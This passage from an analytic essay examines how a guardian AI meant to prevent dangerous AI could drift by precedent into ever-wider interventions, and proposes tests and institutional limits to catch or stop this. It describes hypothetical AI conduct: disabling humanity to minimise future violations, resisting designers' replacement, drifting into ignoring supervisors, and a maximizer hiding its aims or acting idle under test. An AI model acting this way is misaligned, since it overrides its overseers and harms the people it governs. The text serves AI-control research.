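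His main example begins with the common view that it is much worse to harm someone than to fail to benefit them. Every new person will suffer some harm, so an AI that applied this view strictly might conclude that creating people is wrong. If it only refused to help create them, no one would be in much danger. But on one reading of a rule such as "ensure that you do not kill innocent people", the AI should minimize the number of wrongs it will ever commit. It might expect humans to make it help settle the galaxy, and so help create 10²³ people or more. By that count, painlessly disabling the 10 billion or so people alive now would be the smaller wrong.

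The rule against contradicting precedent is ambiguous in the same way. A guardian could treat it as a check on each decision, or it could try to minimize the total number of contradictions it ever commits. Suppose it decides 1,000 cases a year and expects to contradict precedent by mistake in ten of them. If it is minimizing the total, it could prevent those ten mistakes by closing the industry that produces the cases.

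D'Alessandro considers a milder reading, in which the AI minimizes its future violations without committing any in the process. This would rule out killing people to prevent later killings. It would restrain the guardian much less, because intervening in an open case never contradicts a precedent. If closing the industry were an open case, the guardian could close it without committing a violation.

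The same reasoning could lead it to oppose its designers. D'Alessandro describes an AI that expects people to replace it with a version willing to do what it considers wrong. If it regards that version as its future self, or as its responsibility, it seems to have a reason to prevent the replacement. A guardian trying to protect its precedents would likewise have a reason to stop designers from installing a version that would overrule those precedents.

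Adding an absolute prohibition doesn't easily solve the problem. D'Alessandro points out that nearly every act has some chance of causing serious harm, so an AI that may never take such a chance can do almost nothing. Designers could forbid only acts above a certain level of risk, but the level would be arbitrary. The rule would also give the AI no reason to prefer the less harmful of two forbidden acts, even if one would kill a thousand people and the other would kill everyone.

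So a guardian can follow rules and still look ahead, and how it follows the rules matters more than which rules it is given. In an online discussion, D'Alessandro agreed that powerful AI systems would be prone to "unpredictable rules-lawyering behavior", and said that the wording of the rules does not by itself determine how such a system acts.

### Goals inside judgments of similarity

A guardian may also have a goal that nobody gave it as a rule. The theory behind a judgment of similarity often contains a view of what is desirable. Rizzo and Whitman give the example of a rule that the driver behind pays when one car runs into the back of another. The rule has no stated purpose, but it treats the position of the cars as relevant and their colour as irrelevant. One possible justification is that the driver behind can more easily prevent the accident and that the law should keep the total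 cost of accidents and precautions low. Someone who used this theory to decide which accidents were alike would serve that aim in every comparison.

Someone who wants to prevent dangerous AI would liken a scientific paper to a hoard of chips much more readily than a librarian would. A goal therefore affected how the guardian drifted, which is a fair objection to any claim that it drifted without one.

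It doesn't follow that the guardian was a maximizer. A goal can determine which features of a case count without making the guardian look for better ways to achieve it. The guardian checked only whether the warehouse was like the smaller run. A maximizer would have looked for the available action that reduced the danger most, which probably wasn't seizing one warehouse.

The distinction between following precedent and maximizing becomes less clear if the guardian treats cases as similar when they are about equally useful to stop. It would then be estimating results in every case, and precedent would only tell it how large a benefit justified intervening. That threshold could still drift. If the guardian had once intervened for a benefit of 10 units, 9 would seem close enough, and later 8. Precedent would move the threshold in the direction set by the guardian's goal, whereas a maximizer that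 gave intrusion a fixed weight would keep the same threshold. Replaying the cases with the stored decisions reversed would show how much the precedents contribute.

### A maximizer that cites precedents

A guardian that wanted to maximize its control could intervene in every open case without contradicting precedent. It could also give broad reasons for decisions that precedent required, and choose the order in which it heard cases. With the projects at 0.55 and 0.45, it would hear the stronger one first.

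A real maximizer might do this for years, and its records could look much like those of a drifting guardian. So nobody can infer from a series of consistent, well-cited extensions that the guardian had no plan. But drift doesn't need a maximizer, since the two copies separated without one, by following a rule that a ten-line program could carry out.

### Whether a capable guardian would correct itself

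One might expect drift only from an unintelligent guardian, because one capable of managing the world's computing would review its past cases, see where they were heading, and stop.

The guardian would probably notice that its mandate had drifted, but it might not mind. Yudkowsky's person with the pizza has a reason to change because they lost a penny they wanted. The guardian has lost nothing by its own standard. It hasn't gone in a circle or contradicted a precedent, and if its precedents are its only standard, its present boundary is the correct one. Greater intelligence would help it apply those precedents more accurately.

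To see drift as a mistake, a guardian that follows precedent would need a standard outside the case base, such as what its designers intended. It could then compare its hundredth decision with the founding cases and pull back. But it would no longer be following precedent alone, and the correction would depend on whether its idea of the designers' intent was stable. If it inferred that intent from its own past decisions, it would conclude that the designers had meant something like the boundary it already had.

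The objection can also be reversed. A very capable guardian may find that following precedent often gives poor results and gradually stop doing it, while still citing past cases out of habit or politeness. This seems quite possible. Ordinary goal pursuit would then replace drift, and the usual argument about power would apply in full.

### Telling the two apart

The two kinds of expansion should look different over time, at least in their pure forms.

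| | Drift through precedent | Expansion by a maximizer |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | moves only when the guardian decides a case, usually a short way | as fast as its abilities and opportunities allow |
| Incoming cases | stops when they stop | continues without them, and may create them |
| Preparation | none, unless a precedent calls for it | gathers information and resources early |
| Correction | treats an overruled precedent as overruled | looks for another way to the same result |

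Slow growth alone is weak evidence that an AI isn't a maximizer, because a maximizer trying to avoid discovery would also take small steps. And a guardian could drift into resisting correction by analogy from one case to the next. It might first ignore an order from a supervisor's account that a criminal had taken over, and everyone would approve. Later it might ignore a supervisor who had taken a bribe, then one who had believed a false report, and eventually one who, in its view, hadn't understood the situation. By then it would be as hard to correct as any maximizer.

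Shuffling the cases gives a cleaner test. Researchers would give many copies the same few hundred cases in different orders, as written descriptions, so that no copy's decisions affected what it could learn. In the simple setting with founding cases at 0.9 and 0.1, three kinds of guardian would give three patterns:

| How the guardian decides | Where the copies' boundaries end up |
|---|---|
| Intervenes whenever a case is above 0.5 | 0.5 every time |
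| Follows the nearest precedent | scattered between 0.1 and 0.9, averaging 0.5 |
| Intervenes in every open case | close to 0.1 every time |

The order of a list may also affect a language model's answers for reasons unrelated to precedent. As a control, researchers could list the decisions from one finished case base in different orders and see how much the answers changed.

The bottom row doesn't prove that a guardian wants control, because one that merely played safe in every doubtful case would behave in the same way. What separates them is whether the guardian's decision depends on the future. Researchers could give two copies the same case base and the same open case, then tell one that it will handle thousands of similar cases next year and the other that the designers will retire it tomorrow and delete its records. A guardian that only looks back should decide the case identically.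 If the copy with a future intervenes more often, it is probably investing in a precedent. (A careful judge looks ahead as well, but she would be more likely to rule narrowly if she knew that thousands of people would have to live with the result.)

Supervisors could also overrule the decision to block the paper and see what the guardian does with the next one. One overruling isn't enough, because a guardian that follows precedent might still block the next paper by citing the hoard of chips. But if supervisors kept overruling whatever it cited, it would run out of close precedents and let the paper appear. A guardian determined to stop the paper would keep finding reasons, even as they fit less and less well.

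The simplest test for a maximizing agent is to send the guardian no cases for a month but leave it its tools. Drift needs cases, so if the guardian bought chips or read its supervisors' mail that month, drift would not be the cause. The guardian might only be overeager, like the agent that sent out calendar invitations nobody had asked for. A maximizer that suspected a test would do nothing all month, so inactivity is weaker evidence against a maximizer than activity is for one.

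## Rules that limit extension by precedent, and what they cost

Even if supervisors were sure that a guardian was drifting and not seeking control, they would still need some way to keep its mandate from widening. Courts and legislatures have tried many ways to stop one decision from leading to another. Rizzo and Whitman reviewed these and found none foolproof.

One option is to accept that the guardian's mandate may widen. Volokh points out that creating a police department can lead, step by step, to a police state, and in some places it has. People still create police departments because they need them. Designers might decide that stopping a dangerous training run is worth it even if the guardian ends up stopping lecture courses. The other options are meant to let the guardian stop the training run but not the lecture courses, and each gives up some protection.

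Suppose the training run is the only founding case. The table shows which of the guardian's later interventions each rule would prevent first.

| Rule | First intervention it prevents |
|---|---|
| A minimum number of chips | smaller run, if it is below the minimum |
| An appeal to the mandate's purpose | none |
| A ban on interfering with speech | publication |
| Founding cases as the only precedents | hoard |
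| Refusals that count as precedents | course, if the guardian left the paper alone |
| Reasons that list every factor | none |
| Precedents that expire | hoard, if the decision on the smaller run has expired |
| Human approval before a decision becomes a precedent | depends on what the reviewers compare |
| A burden of proof on the guardian | smaller run |
| A special majority for new kinds of target | hoard |
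| Regular reviews of total movement | whichever case comes after the review |

### Fixed lines and purposes

A fixed line replaces comparison with a simple test. In an example from Rizzo and Whitman, a society executes murderers with an IQ of 71 or more and spares the rest. Courts check a number instead of asking whether one defendant resembles another. But the number is somewhat arbitrary, and people can ask why the state may execute someone with an IQ of 71 but not 70. The gradual extension that the line prevented in individual cases can then start again in arguments about where the line should be.

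The guardian's designers could let it stop only runs that use at least 10,000 chips. It then couldn't act against a run on 6,000 chips, or against the hoard, which isn't a run. The guardian couldn't extend its mandate past this limit case by case unless it could change the number. But the method in the researcher's paper cuts the number of chips needed for a dangerous run by 90%. Once builders know the method, they need only 1,000 chips, and the guardian can't stop a run that small. The designers could lower the minimum to 1,000, but they would have to do so in time, and lower it again after the next discovery.

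Another approach is to look at what a rule is for. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule against vehicles in a park. Officials might extend it, through a series of analogies, to motorized toy cars or wheelchairs. They would be less likely to extend it that far if they remembered that the rule was meant to protect pedestrians from traffic accidents.

This works in the park because the rule's purpose is narrower than the word "vehicle", but the guardian's purpose is wider than the wording of its mandate. All five cases make an uncontrollable AI more likely, so the guardian would have more reason to stop the course if it thought about its purpose.

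The designers could give the guardian a second purpose, leaving people alone, but it would then have to weigh two vague aims against each other. Rizzo and Whitman see a similar danger in American obscenity law, which protects works of serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Judges can disagree widely about what has value, and relying on their views could gradually erode the protection.

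A limit is easier to defend if it has a good reason behind it. For instance, courts could void contracts for duress only when someone threatened physical force. Similarly, the designers could let the guardian act against machines but never against speech. The guardian could still seize the hoard, but it would have to let the paper be published.

Even a well-chosen line produces odd results, and each one gives people an argument for moving the line. Under the rule about physical force, a threat to pull out a nearly bald man's last hair would void a contract, but a threat to recount someone's abusive childhood would not, even if it frightened that person far more. Similarly, the guardian might seize chips from an owner with no plans for them while allowing a paper that helps a hundred builders.

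### Changing what counts as a precedent

Rizzo and Whitman observe that if exceptions to a rule set no precedent, nobody could slide towards making too many of them. American free-speech law partly works this way. Courts treat decisions that protect speech as broad precedents and describe restrictions as narrow exceptions. For a guardian, leaving people alone would be the rule and each intervention an exception, but the guardian could then slide towards doing too little. In the drift calculation, a guardian whose only precedents were refusals to intervene ended up leaving alone cases as high as 0.90.

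Comparing new cases only with the founding cases prevents both slides. A guardian with a founding intervention at 0.95 would never act at 0.85 or below, however many cases it decided. The rule also works with the five features. If two cases count as similar when they differ in at most one feature, the smaller run is similar to the training run, but the hoard is not.

This limit has serious drawbacks. If there is also a founding refusal at 0.05, the guardian can leave alone everything below 0.15, but people have to decide the cases in between, which make up 70% of the total if cases are spread evenly over the scale. A real new threat at 0.8 would be one of these, and the guardian would ignore it unless people told it to act. The guardian would also learn nothing from experience, since every decision would rest on the same few examples. And it could still stretch the meaning of words that describe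 a case, such as "imminent".

A less drastic rule still allows new precedents but gives refusals to intervene as much weight as interventions. Suppose the guardian left the researcher's paper alone because it was speech, and recorded that decision. The course is also speech, and it has fewer features that favour intervening than the paper did. Under the result model, the guardian must therefore leave the course alone too. One refusal in a close case can protect many milder cases in this way.

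However, mistaken refusals spread too. If the paper the guardian allowed proved disastrous, it would have to keep allowing similar ones until someone overruled the decision or a new factor distinguished them. Recording refusals also doesn't keep the boundary near the founding cases. In the drift calculation, the guardian that recorded everything still went from 0.95 to about 0.55.

### Reasons that list every factor

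In the earlier example about concealment, the guardian widened its mandate by giving a new reason for a forced decision. Requiring it to cite every factor in favour of an intervention would prevent this, and would in effect replace the reason model with the result model, as Liu and colleagues show.

This rule would not have stopped any of the guardian's steps from the training run to the course. Each step extended precedent to a case that precedent left open, and full reasons make such extensions optional but don't forbid them. To stop them, the designers would also have to let the guardian intervene only when precedent forces it to, and then it couldn't intervene even in the smaller run.

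Full reasons also make precedents weaker. Bench-Capon notes that the 26 factors used for trade-secret cases allow 2²⁶ (about 67 million) possible case descriptions. On the result model, a court that wants to avoid a precedent can too easily find a factor that distinguishes it. A guardian whose precedents were this weak would be hard to predict. Its refusals would be weak precedents too, because a decision to leave one paper alone would protect only papers that shared every point in its favour.

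The designers could ask the guardian for full reasons only when it intervenes, so that its refusals to intervene would keep their wider effect on later cases. Free-speech law takes a similar approach, and this rule carries the same risk that the guardian would gradually become less willing to act.

Bench-Capon's own remedy is to apply precedents one issue at a time. By his count, fewer than 150 precedents would then settle every combination, but the guardian would also have more to extend.

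### Telling the guardian not to defer

Telling the guardian that its past cases are only suggestions might be simpler, but it may only partly limit their influence. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) tested this kind of instruction on AI agents with memories of past successes and failures. The researchers wrote 40 cases about sales, service, medicine and finance in which copying what had earned good ratings before would harm the user or someone else with a stake in the outcome. Without memory, none of the models gave an unsafe response. With memory, they gave unsafe responses 71.8% of the time on average. When the researchers told them to treat the memories as "references" and decide independently, the rate fell to 51.4%.

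In a longer simulation, one agent behaved steadily for 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund request and received a high rating. By round 60 its safety had collapsed, because it had learned to connect refunds with high ratings. The agent was seeking good ratings as well as following an earlier case, so this was not pure drift. But the result suggests that a single stored decision can change many later ones.

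An instruction therefore helps somewhat, but it can't be the only safeguard. Changing the memory itself may work better. *MemEvoBench* (2026) describes a defence in which agents look up outside information when they are uncertain and use a tool to correct their stored memories. This worked significantly better than safety instructions, but because the defence combines two measures, we can't tell from this result alone how much the corrections contributed.

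Corrections would also need a standard for what counts as wrong. An agent's memory can be checked against a refund policy, but the guardian's hoard case may contain no false statement, so someone would have to decide that the guardian should not have seized the chips. If the guardian treated its precedents only as suggestions, the people it governs would lose much of the predictability that made precedent attractive.

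### Letting precedents expire

If precedents expired, a chain of them might break early. Suppose the decision about the smaller run had expired by the time the guardian found the hoard. The guardian could then compare the hoard only with the training run, which differs from it in two features.

The hoard would have to turn up late enough. The drift calculation assumes one case a day, and about one in ten extends the boundary. If precedents lasted 30 days, the boundary would move three more times on average before the newest precedent expired, and by then the guardian would have later decisions to rely on.

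How a system measures age matters too. Lam and colleagues suggest giving each memory a weight that falls according to

w = exp(−(t/η)^κ)

where t is the time since the system last retrieved the memory, η sets how slowly the weight falls, and κ sets the shape of the curve. The system discards a memory when its weight falls below a threshold. If κ is 1, η is 100 days and the threshold is 0.5, a memory lasts for 69 days after its last use. But each use restarts the clock. A precedent that the guardian cites every week would never expire, while a close refusal that it seldom needs would disappear.

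*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that when a system keeps the memories that improve its performance, it gradually forgets those that matter for safety, and later versions have no record that a constraint existed. An attacker can speed this up by adding many near-copies of a safety memory, so that the system merges or deletes the original. To make expiry safe, designers would have to exempt founding cases and close refusals, and count the age of every other precedent from the date it was decided.

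### Asking people to approve each precedent

Storing only verified decisions greatly improved the accuracy of the agents that Xiong and colleagues tested. For the guardian, people could decide which interventions become precedents. On the result model, decisions that precedent already forces add nothing to the case base, so people would need to review only extensions. If the guardian decided 1,000 cases a day and one in ten was an extension, they would have 100 a day to review.

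Whether reviewers would stop the mandate from widening depends on which cases they compare. A reviewer who compares the hoard with the smaller run may well approve the seizure, and then approve blocking the paper because it is like the hoard. A direct comparison between the paper and the original training run would probably lead the reviewer to object. Reviewers should therefore compare each new case with the founding cases first, and ideally form a view before they see which precedent the guardian has cited.

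This kind of approval protects later owners but not the first one. If reviewers refuse to store the decision about the hoard, the guardian can't cite it to block the paper, but the guardian has already seized the chips. Requiring approval before the guardian acts would protect the first owner too, though a training run might finish before the reviewers decide.

### Burdens of proof

A presumption is a more flexible kind of line. In the execution example, the law could presume that anyone with an IQ of 70 or below is intellectually disabled, but let a prosecutor try to prove otherwise. The prosecutor couldn't just argue that 70 is hardly different from 71, because that isn't evidence about the particular defendant. Rizzo and Whitman think that allowing rare exceptions may protect a rule by making it seem less arbitrary. For instance, someone under 18 can ask a court to treat them as an adult,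 while the general age stays at 18.

The designers could require the guardian to leave every project alone unless it shows that the project itself would more likely than not produce an uncontrollable AI. Similarity to a past case would not count as evidence. The guardian would meet this standard for the training run but not for the smaller run, unless it found, say, a plan to train the result further.

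An exception to a presumption may itself become a precedent. If the guardian once overcame the presumption with a detailed written plan, a vague email might seem enough the next time. To prevent this, the designers would have to treat each exception as applying only to its own project.

Such a demanding standard of proof would also prevent the guardian from acting on some serious risks. Suppose, as before, that a missed catastrophe is 99 times as bad as a needless intrusion. If a project has a 40% chance of catastrophe, the expected harm is 0.4 × 99 = 39.6 from leaving it alone and 0.6 from intervening. The guardian would have to leave the project alone because 40% is less than half, even though the expected harm is 66 times greater. A lower standard, such as 10%, would allow intervention in this project, but also in many more harmless ones.

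### Special majorities

Voting ages show how a constitution can stop a rule from shifting in small steps. If officials granted the vote after individual hearings, the voting age might move a month at a time. Rizzo and Whitman note that because the US Constitution guarantees the vote from 18, even a majority could not make 18-year-olds wait another month without an amendment.

The guardian's mandate could likewise list the kinds of things the guardian may act against, and require a two-thirds vote of a human council to add another kind. Idle chips are not a computing project, so the guardian could not seize the hoard without a vote. But the guardian might read "computing project" broadly enough to include a warehouse of chips, and act without a vote. Rizzo and Whitman consider this the main weakness of constitutional limits, since people can present a change to a rule as an application of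 it. Someone other than the guardian would have to decide when a case needs a vote.

The size of the required majority also matters. In Volokh's example about epithets, the court took two steps, by votes of 7 to 2 and 6 to 3. A two-thirds rule would have allowed both, but a rule requiring seven votes would have blocked the second.

A high voting threshold makes bad mandates as hard to change as good ones. If seven of nine council members had to agree to any change, three could keep a harmful power in place. The council could let a simple majority narrow the mandate and require seven votes to widen it, but then five members could remove a power just when people needed it.

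### Measuring from the start

Instead of checking only the latest step, supervisors could compare the guardian's present decisions with those it would have made on its first day.

Supervisors couldn't do this by counting interventions, because the count could also rise when the cases changed. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) found that unsafe behaviour rose over time in agents that processed a stream of emails, whether or not they had memory, because the emails themselves had changed. To isolate the effect of memory, the researchers ran the same test cases on copies of an agent's memory saved at different times. Supervisors could do the same with the guardian each month.

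Lam and colleagues give a mathematical argument for regular correction. If each update to a memory adds an error of at most ε, the total error can reach Tε after T updates. If the system corrects its memory every N updates, the error between corrections stays below about Nε, plus any error that remains after a correction. In the drift calculation, where the boundary falls by 0.005 per case, a correction every 20 cases would limit the average fall to about 0.1.

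The result assumes that each correction brings the memory back close to the truth. Lam and colleagues propose correcting it against an unalterable log of what the agent originally observed. This is a good way to recover a user's real preferences, but a perfect log of the guardian's decisions would include every step of the drift, so supervisors would have to compare its current decisions with the founding cases. If they compared each review only with the previous one and accepted a change of 0.1 every time, they would allow the same drift in larger steps.

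A review also comes after the guardian has acted. If the guardian went from the smaller run to the course in a week, it would have made all four interventions before a monthly review. And a large movement isn't always a mistake, because the guardian may have discovered dangers that its designers missed.

### Dangers nobody foresaw

The main objection to all these limits is that they would prevent a guardian AI from responding to new kinds of danger. Suppose someone finds a way to train an uncontrollable AI on millions of hijacked phones. There is no data centre to shut down or stockpile to seize, and the founding cases contain nothing similar. A guardian that followed those cases strictly would do nothing, although its designers would certainly have wanted it to act.

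Courts value precedent partly because it leaves them some flexibility. Horty (2025) examines how earlier cases can constrain later courts and still leave them free to deal creatively with new situations. A rule that denied a guardian all of that freedom would stop drift, but the guardian would become less useful each time the technology changed. Lam and colleagues describe a similar conflict in AI memory, where a system that rejects whatever contradicts its established facts may refuse to learn that a user has moved house. They regard telling a legitimate update from drift as an unsolved problem.

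One reply is that the mandate can still grow if people amend it openly. The guardian could report the hijacked phones, explain why its mandate doesn't cover them, and ask for permission to act. The council would then vote on a general rule about phones. Phone owners would learn about the new power before the guardian used it, whereas the hoard's owner learned about its power over warehouses only when it took the chips.

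A mandate can also drift through amendments. If the council voted after every hard case, it might approve 0.8 because it had already approved 0.85, then approve lower values still. Voters should see how far the mandate has moved in total, and should debate general categories rather than the urgent case. They could still make bad choices, but they would know that they were changing the mandate.

Slow decisions are a harder problem, because a council might need a month to decide about a run that will finish in three days. The designers could let the guardian pause an unfamiliar project while people decide, provided the pause ends automatically and sets no precedent. Pausing a project does less harm than seizing or destroying it. If the council then lets the project go ahead, people also find out whether it was dangerous.

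But a power to pause can also grow. A guardian that paused the same project every month would effectively ban it, so each project would need a limit on pauses. A guardian could also treat a three-day limit as permission to pause anything for three days, much as the Office of Legal Counsel found support for presidential power in a 60-day limit.

Open amendment also depends on the same institutions whose failings a guardian is supposed to make up for. If those institutions fall behind, as Goertzel expected, the council might be late or divided when it mattered most, and people would die because of the fixed limits on the guardian. If the council can usually decide within the length of a pause, much less is lost by keeping the guardian's mandate narrow.
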